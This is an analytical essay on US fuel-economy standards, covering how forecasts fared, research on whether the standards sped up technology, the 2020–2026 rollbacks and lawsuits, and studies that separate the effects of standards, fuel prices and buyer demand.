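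EPA's 2021 projections were too low for strong hybrids and too high for plug-in hybrids and electric cars. Strong hybrids were already at 9.5 percent in 2024, two years before the agency expected them to reach 7 percent. Plug-in hybrids and electric cars were at just under 10 percent in 2024, and carmakers' preliminary figures for 2025 put them at 12 percent, well short of the 17 percent projected for 2026. These errors are evidence for setting a required result and leaving the method open. A rule based on the technologies that looked promising in 2011 would have had carmakers working on some of the wrong ones.

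Costs are harder to check because, without figures from the carmakers, we can only compare one forecast with another. In January 2017 EPA kept the 2025 targets, noting that carmakers had met the early standards while car sales grew for seven years in a row, according to C2ES. But sales were recovering from a deep recession, so their growth shows only that the standards had not stopped the recovery. California's regulators also found the technology affordable in their own review.

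EPA and NHTSA came to a different conclusion under the next administration, and in 2020 they replaced the targets set in 2012 for 2021 onward with weaker ones. They estimated that the change would cut the cost of a vehicle by more than $1,000 but add $1,125 to $1,425 to its owners' fuel spending. By these estimates, the average buyer had little to gain. Klier and Linn note that the agencies have generally judged fuel-economy standards more favorably than economists have, probably in part because of the agencies' assumptions about technology costs.

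### Whether the standards sped up technology

Official cost estimates can also leave out the engine power that buyers give up. Klier and Linn studied both this loss and whether standards make technology spread faster.

They used US data for model years 2000 to 2012, covering more than 1,300 vehicle versions a year, and European data for 2005 to 2010. Like Knittel, they estimated how fuel use depends on weight and power, and treated any further improvement as better technology. Unlike him, they measured progress separately for each model and knew when each engine had been redesigned. The redesign dates matter because carmakers redesign engines only every seven to ten years and can make only small changes in between.

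The timing is consistent with standards having an effect. Between 2000 and 2007, carmakers used new technology in cars mostly to add power, and fuel use barely changed. After Congress passed the 2007 Act, technology improved twice as fast and fuel use began to fall at about the same rate. The rate of improvement also doubled for light trucks after 2003, when NHTSA tightened their standard. But gasoline prices started to rise in 2003 too, and a recession followed in 2008, so the cause can't be identified from timing alone.

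Klier and Linn therefore compared carmakers with each other. Suppose that one firm's fuel use is 20 percent above what a new standard will allow, and another's is 5 percent above. If standards speed up technology, the first firm's models should improve faster once the government adopts the standard. In simplified form, they estimated

frontier = R × (gap × after) + model effect + year effect + controls

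where the frontier is a model's fuel use at constant weight and power, the gap is the firm's distance from the standard at the start of the data, and "after" is 1 once the government has adopted the standard and 0 before. The model effects remove lasting differences between vehicles, and the year effects remove anything that changed all vehicles equally. A negative R means that firms under more pressure cut fuel use faster.

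Gasoline prices still complicate the comparison because expensive fuel, like the standard, puts the most pressure on firms whose vehicles use a lot of it. The controls address this by allowing separate trends after the new standard for each market segment and for vehicles with different initial fuel use. The estimate then roughly compares two similar sport-utility vehicles, one from a firm far below the standard and one from a firm close to it.

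Researchers found that the truck standards of 2003 and 2007 made technology spread faster and shifted its use from power to fuel economy. The 2007 car standard also sped up the spread, though by less, and the evidence was mixed on whether it shifted technology toward fuel economy. European standards, which replaced a voluntary target that carmakers had missed, also affected the pace but had only a small effect on the balance between power and fuel economy.

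These results are more favorable to the standards than MacKenzie's comparison of firms, which found no reliable effect on technology. Part of the reason may be that MacKenzie's method could miss firms that acted early, whereas Klier and Linn start counting when the government adopts a standard, often two or three years before it applies. However, the firms under most pressure in Klier and Linn's data probably included the two that went bankrupt in 2009, because the American carmakers had historically only just met the car standard while Toyota and Honda exceeded it. New management and federal money, as well as the standards, could have changed the bankrupt firms' engineering plans. The data also end too soon to show whether the standards caused a single jump or a lasting increase in pace.

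Buyers gave up some power for part of the improvement in fuel economy. In the study, 1 percent more horsepower raises a car's fuel use by about 0.24 percent, so a carmaker that wanted 10 percent more mpg from smaller engines alone would have to cut its cars' horsepower by about a third. Klier and Linn estimated what buyers would have paid for the power and torque they lost when a standard raised fuel economy by 10 percent. The loss was worth about as much as the fuel saved for light trucks, and was smaller for cars.

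The average horsepower of the versions on sale rose by 13 percent between 2005 and 2010, more than twice as much as mpg, but carmakers would otherwise have offered even more power. An estimate that counts the fuel savings and the price of new parts but leaves out the power buyers missed out on makes a truck standard look much better for buyers than it was. This comparison doesn't include the benefit to everyone else from lower emissions and oil imports.

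### Cheap gasoline after 2014

Gasoline fell from more than $3.50 a gallon in the summer of 2014 to around $2 by early 2016, while the standards for both cars and trucks kept rising. Fuel was also cheap in the 1990s, but the standards were frozen then, so comparing the two periods helps show what a rising standard can do without high fuel prices.

Average fuel economy did not fall back this time. EPA finds that it has improved in 16 of the 20 years since 2004. In 2019, after several years of mostly cheap gasoline, new vehicles averaged 24.9 mpg on the road, compared with about 19.3 in 2004. Turbochargers, direct injection and stop-start systems continued to spread. Most drivers hardly notice these technologies, so carmakers could add them without persuading buyers to want a more economical car.

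But three years after the deadline, 24.9 mpg was still below the 26 or so that the 2016 standard implied. One reason is that cheap gasoline weakened the standard itself. In 2012 the agencies expected the combined standard for 2017 to be a little over 35 mpg. Their later estimate was 33.8, lower than the 34.1 they had planned for 2016, even though the separate standards for cars and trucks were both higher than those planned for 2016. The agencies' figures imply that they had expected cars to make up 63 percent of new vehicles in 2017, and that the actual share was closer to 53 percent. Under the footprint rules, a firm's target falls when it sells larger vehicles, so the standard put little pressure on vehicle size, the choice that fuel prices influence most.

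Hybrids also lost ground, with their share falling by more than half between 2010 and 2016. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year in a 25-mpg car would save about 110 gallons a year with a comparable hybrid, worth $385 at $3.50 a gallon and $220 at $2. Cheap fuel made hybrids harder to sell, but their share began to fall while gasoline was still expensive. Ordinary engines were improving quickly, and carmakers could meet the standards of those years without selling many hybrids.

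The later recovery suggests that the type of vehicle mattered too. Early hybrids were mostly sedans, which buyers were abandoning. By 2020, according to EPA, carmakers were building over 50 percent more hybrid sport-utility vehicles in the truck class than hybrid sedans and wagons. This fits the findings of *The Effects of Market Size and Fuel Costs on Fuel-Saving Technology Adoption* (Klier, Linn and Zhou, 2016), which uses demographic shifts in demand to show that carmakers add more fuel-saving technology to models that sell well. Part of the cost of a new system is fixed, and a popular model spreads it over more buyers. A later version, *The effects of fuel prices and vehicle sales on fuel‐saving technology adoption*, finds that fuel costs also have a substantial effect. Cheap gasoline therefore makes each gallon saved worth less to the buyer, but it also moves sales toward larger vehicles,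 which gives carmakers more reason to put their best technology in them.

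## 2016 to 2026: the standards are reversed, restored and reversed again

In January 2017 EPA decided to keep the 2025 targets set under President Obama. According to EPA, a rule that it and NHTSA published on April 30, 2020, under President Trump's first administration, replaced the planned increases with increases of 1.5 percent a year for model years 2021 to 2026. Under President Biden, NHTSA raised the standards steeply for 2024 to 2026 and more gently for 2027 to 2031. President Trump's second administration replaced both sets of standards with a rule published on September 30, 2026, which took effect on November 30.

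| Rule | Model years | Yearly increase | Projected fleet average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 2021–2026 | 1.5% | About 40 mpg in 2026 |
| May 2022 | 2024–2026 | 8%, 8%, then 10% | About 49 mpg in 2026 |
| June 2024 | 2027–2031 | 2% for cars, and for light trucks from 2029 | About 50 mpg in 2031 |
| September 2026 | 2022–2031 | 0.9% for cars and 0.5% for light trucks, through 2029 | 34.9 mpg in 2031 |

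Most of the Biden-era increase came from the 2022 rule, which raised the standards in three steps by a total of nearly 30 percent. NHTSA (2022) presented the rule as its response to the law's instruction to conserve energy. The 2024 rule added much less. The Hill reported that the Department of Transportation expected it to save owners a little over $600 in fuel over the life of a vehicle.

The 2026 rule starts instead from what carmakers had already sold, which NHTSA treated as close to the most they could achieve. In the proposal for the rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), the agency explained that it had measured the fuel economy of model year 2022 gasoline and diesel vehicles and added small yearly increases. Lewis (2026), who supported the rollback in comments for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, gives the proposed increases as 0.5 percent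 a year through 2026 and 0.25 percent from 2028. The final increases are somewhat larger, but still about half the average pace of technical progress that Knittel measured. By his estimates, a carmaker could meet the car standard through 2029 and still increase horsepower by about 3 percent a year.

The standard for 2031 is almost exactly the 35 mpg that the 2007 Act had required by 2020.

The rule also lowers the standards for model years 2022 to 2025, whose cars people were already driving. This can't change those cars, but it can erase a maker's shortfall. NHTSA said it went back to 2022 because that was the earliest model year for which it had not finished compliance proceedings. In the 1980s, the agency had refused to reopen the 1984 and 1985 car standards after the fact. NHTSA has now set the standard for model year 2025 three times, in 2020, 2022 and 2026.

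### Why the old target is both 50.4 and 49.3 mpg

When NHTSA issued the 2024 rule, it projected a fleet average of about 50.4 mpg in 2031, AutoInformed reported. Most news stories about the rollback used that number. The 2026 final rule puts the same standards at 49.3 mpg, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

Both figures are forecasts, because the fleet average depends on the mix of vehicles that people buy. NHTSA says this in the 2025 proposal, where it also replaced its 2022 fleet data with data from 2024. The lower figure is therefore probably due to a change in the expected mix, and a small change would be enough. In the newer forecast, the 2024 standards work out to 65.8 mpg for cars and 45.4 mpg for light trucks. At those levels, a fleet of 26 percent cars averages 49.3 mpg and a fleet of 32 percent cars averages 50.4 mpg.

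Sources also disagree about the fleet's current average fuel economy. Common Dreams' *Trump Administration Sued Over 'Callous Giveaway to Big Oil and Big Auto'* cites an NHTSA estimate of 35.4 mpg for model year 2024, which would put the 2031 standard below what carmakers have already achieved. Financial Express' *US eases fuel economy rules* gives 30.1 mpg and attributes it to the Transportation Department. The higher figure is more plausible as a laboratory average. Fuel economy on the road is usually about a quarter lower than in the laboratory, so 30.1 mpg would mean less than 23 on the road, and in EPA's data even gasoline vehicles did better than that in 2024.

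### Whether electric cars count toward what is feasible

NHTSA must ignore credits and electric cars when it decides what is feasible, but the scope of that ban is disputed. In the Biden-era rules, the agency excluded electric cars that firms might build in response to the new standard but counted those already in the fleet. The agency now considers counting them unlawful, and in its 2025 proposal it criticized the 2020 rule from President Trump's first term for the same reason.

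Counting electric cars in the starting fleet makes the standard harder to meet with gasoline cars alone. Suppose a firm sells 90,000 gasoline cars that average 32 mpg and 10,000 electric cars that are officially rated at 300 mpg. (The real ratings come from a Department of Energy formula and vary by model.) The firm's whole fleet averages 35.1 mpg. If NHTSA sets the standard there, a rival that sells only gasoline cars, also averaging 32 mpg, has to make them about 10 percent more efficient before any yearly increase applies. This is the basis for the administration's claim that the old rules amounted to an electric-car mandate.

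If NHTSA leaves the electric cars out, it sets the standard at 32 mpg. But the first firm can still count the electric cars toward compliance, so its gasoline cars need to average only 29.1 mpg. It could make those cars 9 percent less efficient than they are now and still meet the standard.

NHTSA's new reading seems closer to the text, because a baseline that includes electric cars takes their fuel economy into account. ACEEE's *Comments of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy* (2026) objects to leaving plug-in vehicles out of the baseline and says the agency did not propose the maximum feasible standard. The second point doesn't depend on the first, because ordinary hybrids count even if electric cars don't, as the agency says. Most new vehicles still aren't hybrids, so the ban on counting electric cars can't by itself justify an increase of less than 1 percent a year.

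For that, NHTSA relies on economic practicability. It argues that carmakers have limited capital, which they can recover only from what customers can afford, and that a standard should never make them add technology buyers reject. In an appendix to the proposal's economic analysis, NHTSA interprets buyers' reluctance to choose high-mpg models as a preference for other features. The concern is reasonable, given how much engine power buyers gave up under earlier standards. But a standard that can require only what buyers already want can't do much to conserve energy, which is its legal purpose.

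The carmakers also made the point about demand. Plug-in vehicles made up 6.05 percent of the 2024 market, excluding firms that sell only plug-ins, such as Tesla, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026). The dealers' association, NADA (2026), said NHTSA had chosen 50.4 mpg to carry out President Biden's executive order on clean cars when electric cars were a tenth of deliveries.

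### Crossovers become cars again

By 2025, 68 percent of new vehicles met the legal definition of a light truck. NHTSA concluded that most of these could not realistically drive off road and were of little use for moving cargo. It blamed the old rules for the near disappearance of the station wagon and for features that carmakers added only to qualify for the easier standard, much as Subaru had done with the Outback.

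From model year 2030, a vehicle will no longer count as a truck because it has three rows of seats. It can qualify as one through a new "work factor" that measures how much it can carry and tow. To qualify as an off-road vehicle, it will have to meet all four remaining clearance requirements, instead of four out of five. NHTSA had proposed to start in 2028 but gave carmakers two more years to plan.

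The change moves a large part of the market from the truck class to the car class. The new standards for 2031 are 40.2 mpg for cars and 26.4 for light trucks, and the overall average of 34.9 mpg implies that about 71 percent of vehicles will count as cars. The same calculation under the old definitions gives 26 percent. Many reports compared each class directly with the 2024 rule, which is misleading. The 40.2 mpg standard covers millions of crossovers that would otherwise have had a truck target, and the truck standard drops by 14.4 percent in 2030 mainly because those lighter vehicles leave the class. Comparing the overall averages is fairer, and going from 49.3 to 34.9 mpg allows the average new vehicle to burn 41 percent more fuel per mile.

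The change addresses a complaint that the National Research Council's committee made in 2002. The department argues that the new definitions will bring back hatchbacks, wagons and other small vehicles, as ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026) reports. They remove most of the reward for raising a family car's suspension, but that reward came from the pressure to meet the standard, and little of that pressure was left by 2026. The definitions will matter more if a later government tightens the standards again.

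### How fines rose and then disappeared

For about twenty years the fine was $5.50 for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. NHTSA raised it to $14 for model year 2019 to catch up with inflation, and it reached $17 for 2024. American brands, which had rarely paid fines before, began to pay them. General Motors paid about $128 million for model years 2016 and 2017, and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, Jeep and Ram, paid more than $500 million for 2016 to 2020.

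At $17 per tenth of an mpg, the penalty was no longer trivial. A company that averaged 34.9 mpg in 2031 against a standard of 49.3 would have owed about $2,450 a vehicle. That is nearly twice what NHTSA now says the weaker standard would save on an average vehicle, so a company that thought only about money would have had good reason to comply.

In July 2025, Congress set the fine for missing a standard to zero in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law. The change applied to model years 2022 and later. The standards remained law, and a company that misses one is still out of compliance.

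EPA's carbon dioxide limits for cars had been the other source of pressure, and they rested on the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. EPA repealed that finding in February 2026, according to The Post Newspaper's *RRC Commissioner Wayne Christian Applauds Trump Administration’s Rollback of Biden-Era Fuel Standards* (2026). EPA also ended the credit that had encouraged firms to install stop-start systems. The federal government struck down the waivers that let California set its own rules and ended the tax credit for electric-car buyers, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). By the time NHTSA finished its rule, carmakers no longer faced the fine, the separate federal limit or the possible California standard that they had faced in 2012.

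### What happened to credits

A carmaker that misses the standard will not pay more for another firm's credits than it would owe in fines, so when the fine went to zero, the most a profit-seeking buyer would pay fell to almost nothing. Some firms may still buy credits to be able to say they complied, or in case a later Congress restores the fine.

The main sellers of credits were makers of electric cars. The Western Journal's *Trump DOT Kills Biden's Fuel Rules to Drop New Car Prices* quotes Jason Isaac, of the American Energy Institute, as saying that Tesla earned more than $2 billion from credits in 2024 because its rivals found them cheaper than penalties. That total includes credits under other programs, such as California's, so it overstates what Tesla earned from CAFE. Tesla's quarterly reports show credit revenue of $417 million in the third quarter of 2025, the first after Congress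 acted, down from $739 million a year earlier. But credit revenue was already down by about half in the second quarter, so the new law can't be the only cause.

NHTSA's rule goes further and ends trading between companies for credits earned from model year 2028 on. Credits earned through 2027 remain usable for five more model years, and a carmaker can still move credits between its own fleets and between years. NHTSA called the old system a windfall for electric-car makers and said the firms buying credits could have spent the money improving their own vehicles.

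Some automakers bought credits because improving their own vehicles cost more. Trading let the cheapest improvements happen first, whichever company made them, and rewarded companies for exceeding the standard. Losing it matters little while there is no fine for missing the standard. The National Law Review points out that the loss would matter more if a future administration tightened the standards, or Congress restored the fines, without bringing trading back. A maker of large pickups would then have to meet the whole standard itself.

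### How product plans changed

Carmakers changed their plans, though the fine was only one of several reasons. In October 2025 General Motors told investors it would take a $1.6 billion charge for cutting back electric-car production. It expected fewer people to buy electric cars because Congress had ended the buyers' tax credit and emission rules were weakening. That December Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion as it canceled electric models and moved toward hybrids and gasoline vehicles.

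These decisions support the claim that regulation and subsidies had pushed both firms to invest in electric cars beyond what customers wanted. They are weaker evidence about fuel economy standards alone, because the tax credit, the fines and the carbon dioxide limit all ended within about a year, and the firms had no reason to work out how much each one had mattered.

NHTSA expected some manufacturers to beat the new standard in 2027, partly because they had already installed technology to meet the earlier standards. If that is right, the Biden-era standards made firms build more efficient cars, even though Congress removed the penalty before the strictest of them applied.

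### The government's own estimates

NHTSA estimates that the rule will cut the up-front cost of an average vehicle by about $1,290, up from $900 in the proposal. It also expects owners to spend more than $1,600 extra on fuel over the vehicle's life, and the country to burn about 121 billion more gallons of gasoline through 2050, an increase of 4.6 percent, according to AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026), which cites Reuters. By the government's figures, the average buyer loses a little over $300. The 2020 rollback had a similar result, with buyers spending about as much on extra fuel as they saved on the vehicle.

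The fuel estimate is much smaller than the change in the standards would suggest. If the average vehicle got 34.9 mpg in the laboratory instead of 49.3, it would burn about 1,700 more gallons over 150,000 miles on the road, which would cost roughly $5,000 at $3 a gallon. NHTSA's figure is about a third of that. Discounting future fuel costs would explain some of the gap. The agency probably also expects carmakers to beat the new standard and assumes they would have met the old one partly with electric cars and credits.

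Both estimates assume that carmakers would otherwise obey the 2024 standards, which was doubtful once the fine was zero. If many firms would have ignored those standards, the 2026 rule saves buyers less than $1,290 and wastes less fuel than its critics fear. Much of each effect would then result from Congress's decision in 2025 to eliminate the fine.

The US Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* adds that the rule will save Americans $138 billion over five years, prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries and save 1,900 lives. At about 16 million vehicles a year, a saving of $1,300 each comes to $104 billion over five years, so the $138 billion must include something else. The safety benefit depends on people replacing old cars with safer new ones because prices are lower. That could happen, but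 $1,300 is only 2.6 percent of the $49,855 that the average new vehicle cost in July. The claimed benefit also assumes that carmakers pass the whole saving on to customers.

The department said in the government's announcement that yearly oil consumption would be about 1.3 billion barrels lower in 2050. Boston 25 News' *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules* explains that the comparison is with consumption in 2024. New cars replace less efficient old ones under almost any standard, so consumption can fall from its 2024 level and still be higher than it would have been under the old rule.

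Opponents' numbers need similar care. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) credits the existing standards with saving 64 billion gallons, about half the increase in fuel use that NHTSA projects from the rollback. NHTSA's figure is probably higher because the 2026 rule undoes the 2022 increases in the standards as well as the 2024 ones.

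### The lawsuits

On October 2, five environmental and consumer groups asked a federal appeals court to review the rule: the Center for Biological Diversity, the Conservation Law Foundation, the Environmental Defense Fund, Public Citizen and the Sierra Club. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced the same day that a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities had also sued (*Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback*, 2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota, Ford and Volkswagen, sided with the government. Both cases were still pending when the rule took effect.

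The environmental groups argue that 34.9 mpg can't be the "maximum feasible" average. The courts were lenient on this question in the 1980s, partly because NHTSA had found that General Motors and Ford had made a real effort and had run out of time. It is harder to say that carmakers have run out of time to meet a standard for 2031.

NHTSA has a stronger position on electric cars because the statute restricts what it may consider. But since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so they will have to decide for themselves what "consider" means. If they accept NHTSA's interpretation, that interpretation could also bind a later administration that wants higher standards.

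A victory for the states and environmental groups would have little immediate effect on the cars people can buy, because the court could restore the old standards but not the fine for missing them.

### Expensive gasoline in 2026

NHTSA proposed the rule in December 2025, when gasoline was cheap. A war with Iran then disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Gasoline rose from about $2.98 a gallon before the war to $4.40 on October 2, according to CBS News' *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over rollback of vehicle mileage rules* (2026). The average was close to $4.50 in late September, when the government announced the final rule.

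NHTSA had relaxed the standards in the 1980s as gasoline became cheap, but in 2026 it relaxed them while drivers were paying 50 percent more for gasoline than before the war. The administration's argument had moved from the cost of fuel to the price of the car. The United States also now produces more oil than any other country, though its drivers still pay a price that depends on the world market.

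Jason Schwartz of New York University told Truthout that weaker standards leave households more exposed to such price shocks (*Trump Rollback of Fuel Economy Standards Will Deal Blows to Climate*). When gasoline rises by $1.50 a gallon, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year pays $720 more a year at 25 mpg and about $515 more at 35 mpg. The estimate of $1,600 in added fuel costs also depends on the price of gasoline. If it assumes $3 a gallon, the same fuel would cost $2,400 at $4.50.

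Fuel is now expensive and the standards carry no fines, which is close to the experiment that was missing in the early 1980s. If mpg responds to fuel prices as weakly as the later studies found, a 50 percent price increase would eventually raise the average for new vehicles by up to about 8 percent, from 35.4 mpg to roughly 38. That would be comfortably above the 2031 standard but far below the 49.3 mpg that the 2024 rule called for.

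The result will take years to appear. EPA's latest figures end with preliminary data for model year 2025, and most buyers of those cars chose them before the war. The cars on sale in 2026 also reflect decisions companies made under the Biden-era standards, so even a sharp increase in mpg in 2027 would be partly due to them. Fuel prices could also fall again if the strait reopens, and carmakers may not redesign their cars for a shock they expect to pass.

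So far the large carmakers have not treated expensive gasoline as a reason to keep the old standards. John Bozzella, who leads their alliance, said those standards had required a switch to electric vehicles that did not match customer demand. No large carmaker defended the standards as Chrysler had in 1985, and the companies with the most to lose from weaker standards sold only electric cars.

Sue Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, told NPR that the change would give American firms less practice building the cars that other countries, and eventually Americans, will want. The alliance told the court that carmakers need "certainty and stability in the standards". This rule is unlikely to provide that, because a vehicle a company approves now will reach showrooms around 2030, after the next presidential election.

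## Standards, fuel prices and buyers: the evidence across fifty years

No single period shows whether the law, gasoline prices or buyers made cars more efficient, but comparing the periods helps. The table's figures for the technical frontier come from Knittel's year effects for cars. The table leaves out the recession years 2009 and 2010.

| Model years | Car standard, mpg | Gasoline price after inflation | Average mpg of new vehicles | Technical frontier |
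|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1977 | None yet | Rises after the embargo | Cars go from 14.2 to 17.6 | Fast from 1975 |
| 1978–1981 | Rises from 18 to 22 | Rises sharply | Rises | Fast |
| 1981–1985 | Rises from 22 to 27.5 | Falls | Cars reach 27.0 | Fast, but slowing |
| 1985–1990 | Falls to 26, returns to 27.5 | Low from 1986 | Cars peak at 28.6 | About 1.7% a year |
| 1990–2003 | 27.5 | Mostly low | Flat or slightly down | 1–2% a year |
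| 2004–2008 | 27.5 | Up more than 70% | Cars up about 10% | About 1.5% a year |
| 2011–2014 | Rises | High | Rises | Faster than before 2007 |
| 2014–2020 | Rises | Low | Rises slowly | New technology keeps spreading |
| 2021–2025 | Weakened in 2020, raised in 2022 | Jumps, then eases | Rises, partly through electric cars | New technology keeps spreading |
| 2026 | Weakened, with no fine | Up about 50% | Not yet known | Not yet known |

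The Mackinac Center says the government has raised the standards only when gasoline prices were rising, perhaps because politicians wanted to appear to be responding to the prices. That is roughly true of the two big laws. The 1975 Act followed the oil embargo, and the 2007 Act came during a long climb in prices. But standards take effect years after Congress adopts them, and by then prices may have started falling. The car standard rose by a quarter between 1981 and 1985 while gasoline got cheaper, and it rose again after the price fell in 2014. Without that delay, it would be nearly impossible to separate the effects of the standards from those of gasoline prices.

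Small and Van Dender (2005), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, describe how hard it can be to separate the effects of standards and fuel prices. Haughton and Sarkar, who studied US states from 1970 to 1991, measured the pressure from standards as the gap between each year's standard and the mpg of 1975. This measure tracked the highest gasoline price to date so closely that they dropped it from most of their calculations. They then found that fuel economy responded to the gasoline price only when it passed its previous peak. Buyers may really behave this way, but the price was setting records in the same years that the standards began to rise, so the standards could have produced the same pattern.

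The years from 2004 to 2008 are the best test of price alone, at least for cars, and they show a modest response. The years from 1973 to 1977 are a weaker test because the prospect of a law and the new catalytic converters also affected those cars. In 2026 fuel prices and standards again moved in opposite directions. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Higher Gas Prices May Affect CAFE and Vehicle Purchase Choices* notes the irony that NHTSA weakened a law passed in response to an oil shock during the largest oil shock in decades.

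### Comparing states

Small and Van Dender used data on US states from 1966 to 2001 to estimate how far the average adult drove, how many vehicles people owned, and how much fuel those vehicles burned per mile. They had to estimate all three jointly because each affects the others. Someone with a long commute has a reason to buy a more fuel-efficient car, so estimating only the effect of mpg on driving will confuse cause and effect.

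To measure how binding the standard was, they used data from before 1978 to estimate what mpg drivers wanted at given prices and incomes. They projected that forward and compared it with the standard, adjusted for real driving. By this measure, the standard was above what drivers wanted in every year from 1978 to 2001. The gap widened quickly for six years and then shrank, and by 2001 the standard was barely binding. Anderson and Sallee's low estimate of the cost of compliance in the 2000s fits this well. But the method projects a pattern from twelve years of data over the next twenty-four, so the gap for the 1990s is much less certain than the gap for 1980.

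State data are also better for estimating the effect of fuel prices than the effect of standards. Gasoline prices vary by state, mostly because of taxes, but every state faces the same federal standard in a given year. Small and Van Dender found that a 1 percent rise in the price of gasoline eventually cuts fuel use by 0.43 percent, and that about half of this comes from less driving. The other half implies that mpg rises by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 percent, at or slightly above the top of the range in the later studies that Greene relied on.

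### Comparing countries

Zachariadis and Clerides (2006), in *The impact of standards and fuel prices on vehicle fuel efficiency*, compared 18 countries. Their data cover the United States from 1975 and most of the others from 1980 or later, with cars and light trucks separate for the United States and Canada. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(fuel use) = λ ln(last year's fuel use) + s ln(standard) + p ln(gasoline price) + other terms

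where fuel use and the standard are both in liters per 100 kilometers for new vehicles. Part of any response arrives in the first year and the rest follows gradually, so the long-run effect of the standard is s ÷ (1 − λ), and likewise for the price. The table converts their coefficients into the effect of a 10 percent change.

| | Standard 10% tighter: first year | Long run | Gasoline 10% more expensive: first year | Long run |
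|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2.4% less fuel | 6.8% | 0.9% less fuel | 2.7% |
| European Union | 2.2% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| All 18 countries | 1.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 2.7% |

Zachariadis and Clerides write that standards had the largest effect in North America, but their coefficients show the largest effect in Europe. They calculate that raising the old 27.5 mpg car standard by 3 mpg would improve the fuel economy of new cars as much as adding 45 cents to a gallon of gasoline at 2004 prices. The equivalent for total fuel use is only 36 cents, because expensive gasoline also makes people drive less.

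The price estimates agree with the other studies, but the estimates for standards deserve less confidence. The North American figure is only marginally significant and comes from four series, all from closely linked markets. In Europe the "standard" was a voluntary target that the industry agreed with the European Commission in the late 1990s. Carmakers presumably agreed to a target near what they already expected to build, so a close match between target and result doesn't show that the target caused the result.

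Zachariadis and Clerides also found that fuel use in seven European countries and Japan behaved differently once targets existed. But they put the change in 1995, and they say the European targets date from 1998. Something else must have contributed in the first three years, perhaps the growing popularity of diesel cars.

Perhaps the most useful result from Clerides and Zachariadis is that, after allowing for prices, standards and incomes, they found no underlying tendency for new cars to use less fuel over time. Engineers may still have been improving the cars, since Knittel found that progress goes into weight and power unless something pushes it toward mpg. In the published version of their paper, *The effect of standards and fuel prices on automobile fuel economy* (2008), Clerides and Zachariadis conclude that fuel prices would have to stay high for more than a decade to save as much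 fuel as tighter standards. They did not examine whether the savings were worth what they cost.

### Patents

Neither kind of comparison shows where the technology came from. In *Fueling the Innovative Process*, Crabb and Johnson (2007) compared oil prices between 1980 and 1999 with the monthly share of US patents that covered engines, electric drive and related parts. They dated each patent by its application and allowed for the stock of earlier inventions, which can make new ones easier or leave fewer good ideas to find. A $5-a-barrel rise in the cost of domestic oil raised the share by about 9 percent at once and by more over time.

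Oddly, patents fell in the main version when imported oil became more expensive relative to domestic oil, but rose in one of the checks. The count also includes every patent for an internal combustion engine, many of which must have had more to do with power than with fuel. Still, domestic oil prices had a positive effect on patents in every version that included them.

Crabb and Johnson (2010) added the CAFE standards to the published version of their study, *Fueling Innovation*, and found no evidence that the standards led to more patents. If it covered similar years to the earlier version, this was a weak test, because the car standard hardly changed after 1985 and the effect of a nearly constant standard is hard to detect.

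The result is still believable, because patents record inventions, and carmakers met the standards mainly by fitting parts that already existed. Crabb and Johnson describe a similar pattern in a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogs. Higher energy prices had little effect on the overall pace of technology, but they led sellers to offer more of the efficient models that were already feasible. A standard could have the same effect on cars without leading to new patents. Klier and Linn later measured the technology in vehicles on sale and did find that standards affected its adoption.

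### What buyers do when gasoline gets expensive

Demand is the third explanation, and it overlaps with price because gasoline prices affect mpg mostly by changing what people want to buy. *The Price of Gasoline and the Demand for Fuel Economy* (Klier and Linn, 2009) isolated that effect using monthly sales of each model from 1978 to 2007. A 2005 Honda Civic sold in September 2004 is physically the same as one sold the following May, so if Civic sales rise relative to pickup sales when gasoline prices jump between those months, improvements to the Civic can't be the cause.

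They found that an extra dollar a gallon for gasoline raises the average mpg of vehicles sold by 0.5 to 1 mpg. The rise in gasoline prices from 2002 to 2007 explained nearly half of the market share that American carmakers lost in those years, and nearly half of the decline in the share of large sport-utility vehicles.

Mpg rises by 0.12 percent for each 1 percent increase in the fuel price. A 70 percent price rise would add between 6 and 7 percent to mpg, out of the roughly 10 percent that cars gained between 2004 and 2008. So perhaps two-thirds of that gain came from people choosing different models, and the rest from changes in the models. The split is rough, because Klier and Linn's figure covers trucks as well as cars, and buyers in 2008 may have reacted more strongly than usual to record prices.

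This shows that buyers consider fuel costs, but not whether they give them enough weight. Suppose one car gets 25 mpg and another gets 30. Over 12,000 miles a year, the second saves 80 gallons, or $240 at $3 a gallon. Twelve years of these savings are worth about $2,130 today to someone who discounts future money at 5 percent a year, and about $1,300 to someone who discounts it at 15 percent. A buyer who would pay only $1,300 more for the second car may be overlooking part of the savings, or may discount at 15 percent because they have credit-card debt.

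Economists disagree about whether car buyers undervalue fuel savings. Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, in *Are Consumers Myopic?* (2013), used dealers' records of new and used car sales to measure how the prices and sales of more and less efficient models changed with the price of gasoline. The discount rates they inferred were mostly in the range of interest rates on car loans, so they found little sign that buyers undervalue fuel. Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (2021), studied what happened after Hyundai and Kia admitted in 2012 that they had overstated the mpg of many models. If buyers fully valued fuel, the prices of those cars would have fallen by a dollar for each dollar of extra fuel, but they fell by only about 15 to 40 cents. Any damage to the companies' reputations would have pushed prices down further, so it can't explain the small drop.

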